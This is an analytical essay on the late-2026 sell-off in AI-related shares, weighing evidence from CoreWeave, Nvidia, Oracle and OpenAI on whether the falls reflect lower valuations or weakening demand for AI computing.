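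On 3 November, American voters backed candidates and local measures that would restrict data centres. Share prices rose the next day, then fell on 5 November. According to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026), AMD dropped 17.3%, CoreWeave 9.8% and Nvidia 9.3%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost between 2% and 4%. Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026) reports that the analyst Dan Ives had told clients that growth in capital expenditure would peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029.

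The week to 20 November was worse. The Philadelphia semiconductor index lost 17.1%, its largest weekly fall since 2001 (Faisal, *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market*, 2026). On Friday the Nasdaq 100, which covers the exchange's largest non-financial companies, passed the 20% fall that defines a bear market but closed just short of it (Lange, *Charlie Bilello Flags the Nasdaq 100's First Bear Market Since April 2025*, 2026).

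It reached that mark again during trading on Wednesday 25 November, at about 25,100 against an autumn high of roughly 31,500, according to the market report *Nasdaq 100* (2026). *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, put the loss in market value since the peak at more than $8.5 trillion. The market recovered most of the day's losses by the close, and ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) shows the Nasdaq Composite ending only 0.6% lower. Headlines about a bear market that day therefore described a few hours of trading. Shares rose again two days later, but the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008, according to The Korea Times' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

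On Friday 4 December the Composite fell 2.4% after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was no higher than two months before. Nvidia lost 7.8% and Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). In Tokyo, SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within the day. But according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, so investors were mainly selling AI shares.

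The market's history gives little guidance about what comes next. By mid-November 2026, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 10% from a record high three times that year. *The Nasdaq-100 Is Doing Something It Did Only in 2000 and 2018* (Phillips, 2026) found as many such falls in only two earlier years. The falls in 2000 led into the dotcom crash, but the index set new records within months of the falls in 2018.

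### What AI companies were selling

CoreWeave's revenue for July to September was $3.66 billion, up from $1.37 billion a year earlier. On 10 November it raised its 2026 revenue forecast from $12.4–13.2 billion to $13.0–13.3 billion, according to trend.at's *US-Cloud-Anbieter CoreWeave übertrifft Erwartungen* (2026). The midpoint rose by 2.7%, shortly after the shares had lost more than 40% in a month. The share price had therefore fallen by at least 42% relative to expected sales, so on this measure the whole fall came from a lower multiple.

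Debt partly explains why the multiple moved so far. CoreWeave paid $846 million in net interest, 23% of its revenue, and lost $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). It also ruled out new unsecured borrowing for now. An analyst quoted in Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026) called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". Shareholders could reasonably worry about how the company pays for its chips without doubting demand for them.

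Rents and contracts give strong evidence of growing demand. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that prices for CoreWeave's older chips, from Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper generations, rose 30% to 50% in one quarter. Old chips should become cheaper as better ones arrive, so this rise suggests a shortage. Oracle reported that customers were using 97.9% of its AI chips and that it had renewed expiring contracts at a 20% premium. Its cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121% to $7.39 billion. At both companies, price and quantity rose together, as happens when demand grows faster than supply.

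The television presenter Jim Cramer said CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, had told him that customers wanted ten times the capacity available for 2027. This secondhand claim deserves caution, because some of those customers are probably asking other cloud companies for the same computing. On the results call, Intrator said only that the company was "largely sold out through 2027".

Deposits partly support him. Customers paid CoreWeave $2.1 billion in advance during the quarter, and it expected about $9 billion in prepayments, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). Paying in advance makes duplicate orders less likely, but $9 billion is only 7% of CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog. The advances also mean that customers are now financing CoreWeave's construction, so if some of them run short of money,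 it will lose revenue and a source of funding at the same time.

Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). This was 42% more than in the quarter to April. On 5 November its shares had been 2.6% below their price at the start of the year, so their price had roughly halved relative to past sales. The fall relative to expected sales must be smaller, because investors in January already expected Nvidia to grow quickly.

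Most of these figures describe the months before share prices fell:

| Evidence | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's utilisation | 97.9% | June to August |
| Oracle's renewal prices | Up 20% | June to August |
| CoreWeave's rents for older chips | Up 30–50% in a quarter | July to September |
| CoreWeave's revenue | Up 168% in a year | July to September |
| Nvidia's revenue | More than doubled in a year | August to October |
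| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Flat at about $50 billion | October and November |

Only one figure covers a period entirely after the peak, and it is the only weak one. The good summer results show that demand was strong when the sell-off began, but demand could have weakened afterwards. Nvidia's results extend further into the autumn, but they measure what its customers were building, not how much people were using AI.

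### Interest rates, voters and Nvidia's chief executive

Interest rates were high throughout, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise them again in December. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.90% on 4 November to 5.02% a month later. If the discount rate rises by the same 0.12 percentage points, a share priced at 25 times next year's dividend loses about 3% of its value, and one priced at 50 times loses nearly 6%. The Nasdaq Composite fell about 6% over that month. The rise in yields could therefore explain half of the fall or more, depending on how far in the future investors expected profits to come.

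Interest rates explain the individual days less well. Bond yields dropped on 5 November, 25 November and 4 December, when AI shares were falling. This doesn't rule out rates as a cause, because investors who sell shares often buy bonds, which pushes yields down. But news about rates is unlikely to have triggered the falls on days when bond investors were becoming less worried about rates. On 4 December, a weak report on American jobs led traders to expect fewer rate rises in 2027, which should have helped companies that expect most of their profits far in the future.

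The votes on 3 November restricted supply. If communities block data centres, chipmakers sell less, but companies that already own computing capacity can charge more for it. Ives estimated that at least 10% of 800 to 1,000 planned American sites would disappear. On 5 November, chipmakers' shares fell several times as far as those of the big cloud companies, which roughly fits this account. CoreWeave also owns capacity, yet its shares fell almost 10%. It planned to spend $37–39 billion in 2026, about three times its revenue, so its value depends mostly on sites it has yet to build.

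Nvidia had troubles of its own. Its co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November amid a scandal, and the shares lost 23% in the week to 20 November. The board reinstated him the following Monday. 凤凰网 reports that the shares rose 31% that day, which took them back to slightly above their price before the bad week:

0.77 × 1.31 = 1.01

Huang's departure can therefore account for almost all of Nvidia's loss that week, but it explains less of the fall in the market as a whole. Nvidia contributed about 23% of the Nasdaq 100's fall between its record and 25 November, or 4.6 of the 20 percentage points. Even if Huang's resignation caused all of that, losses at other companies lowered the index by about 15%. On 3 December, senators questioned Huang about advanced chips that had reached China, and Nvidia looked likely to miss the next day's deadline for its quarterly filing. Both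 could have lowered its share price on 4 December without any news about demand.

Six chip companies accounted for more than 60% of the index's fall by 25 November. They included Lam Research and Applied Materials, which sell machinery to chipmakers. Under the accelerator effect, such firms should suffer most when investors expect construction to slow, even if people go on using more AI. The fall also seems to conflict with Wang and Chen's verdict, since they considered chipmakers among the companies best supported by revenue. But a company with solid sales today can still lose much of its value if those sales depend on customers building faster every year.

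### A correction with demand intact

The case for a correction depends on computing being scarce. Until at least September, customers were renting nearly all the computing on offer and paying more for old chips. Croucher notes the ECB's finding that the hyperscalers' earnings had so far broadly kept up with expectations. If expected earnings did not change while the Composite fell 12%, the whole fall came from a lower ratio of price to expected earnings. If expected earnings rose 3%, that ratio fell 15%.

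Investors also had good reasons to pay less for the same earnings. Free cash flow had turned negative at most hyperscalers, neoclouds were paying more to borrow, and the votes had made future construction less certain. Croucher calls the sell-off a verdict on how companies finance AI. Ma quotes the market analyst Ed Yardeni, who thinks tighter finance could prolong the boom by discouraging overinvestment. AMD's shares fell about 7% on 4 December, even though its finance chief expected revenue to grow more than 80% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026). A company's own forecast is not neutral evidence, but AMD had not announced any loss of customers.

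On this reading, OpenAI's flat revenue is a problem for OpenAI, not a sign of weak demand for AI. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) describes poor reviews of the company's latest model and growing competition from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If spending on AI models rose 10% in two months while OpenAI's share of it fell from 40% to 36.4%, its revenue would barely change. Because of overbidding, developers' targets add up to more than forecast demand, so at least one developer must miss its target even if total demand matches the forecast.

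Anthropic's shares were roughly flat on 4 December, at 45% above their November IPO price. On 24 November they had been below that price. Investors can hardly have learned enough about Anthropic's customers in ten days to justify so large a change, which is another reason to be careful about inferring demand from share prices.

### An early sign of weaker demand

OpenAI is too large for investors to dismiss its results as one company's bad luck. Its annualised revenue was about 20% below its internal target, which implies a target of roughly $62 billion. Other AI suppliers had planned around that growth. Shares in Broadcom and AMD fell about 8% during trading on 4 December, and CoreWeave's fell 12%, so investors seem to have feared a drop in total orders for chips and computing. If they had thought customers were moving to Anthropic, they would have had less reason to sell shares in companies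 that supply the whole industry.

Oracle would be one of the first to suffer. It had $664 billion of contracted future revenue, more than seven times the revenue it expects in its 2027 financial year, and OpenAI is one of its major customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised, WSJ reports* (2026). In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. If that agreement still stands, it averages about $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annual revenue at its November rate. Even with 97.9% of its chips in use today, Oracle can have a backlog that OpenAI cannot afford.

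OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, and a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it could continue at this rate for almost three years. But it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it wanted. If investors became more reluctant, OpenAI would probably cut its orders long before the cash ran out, and a fall in valuations would then reduce demand for computing.

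OpenAI's reported revenue is flat rather than falling, and the figure is rough. Companies usually calculate annualised revenue by multiplying up a recent period, so a month with sales of $4.2 billion becomes about $50 billion a year. An unusual payment of $300 million in that month would add $3.6 billion to the annual figure. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. Paid use could also have grown while revenue stayed flat. If OpenAI's average price fell 10% over the two months, paid use would have grown 11%. OpenAI also said that annualised revenue from businesses had doubled between July and September, so any weakness is either very recent or mostly among consumers.

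Up to 4 December, the evidence fits a correction in valuations better than a fall in demand. Rents for old chips rose, which is hard to explain if customers were losing interest, and one developer's loss of market share is enough to explain its flat sales. This judgement deserves only moderate confidence because so little of the evidence comes from after the peak.

### What each reading predicts

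Oracle's next quarterly results will cover September to November, which includes most of the sell-off. If demand is intact, Oracle's chips should still be almost fully in use, and customers should renew at or above their old prices. Rents for CoreWeave's older chips should hold, and the prepayments it expects should arrive on time. Anthropic, Google and other rivals should be gaining the growth that OpenAI has lost.

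If demand is weakening, rents for old chips should be among the first figures to fall. Customers would ask to delay deliveries or shorten contracts, and some prepayments would come late. The model developers' combined revenue would grow more slowly or shrink, even counting the customers that rivals won from OpenAI. Cloud companies might keep reporting high utilisation and large backlogs for several months, because customers signed most of the contracts before the peak.

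Paid use could also keep rising while rents fall. That would mean builders had added computing faster than demand grew, and owners would lose money in a growing market, as railway shareholders did after 1845. The votes against data centres make this less likely in America for a while, since fewer new sites will open. But Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said in November that every hyperscaler was considering building abroad, and data centres there can compete for many of the same customers.
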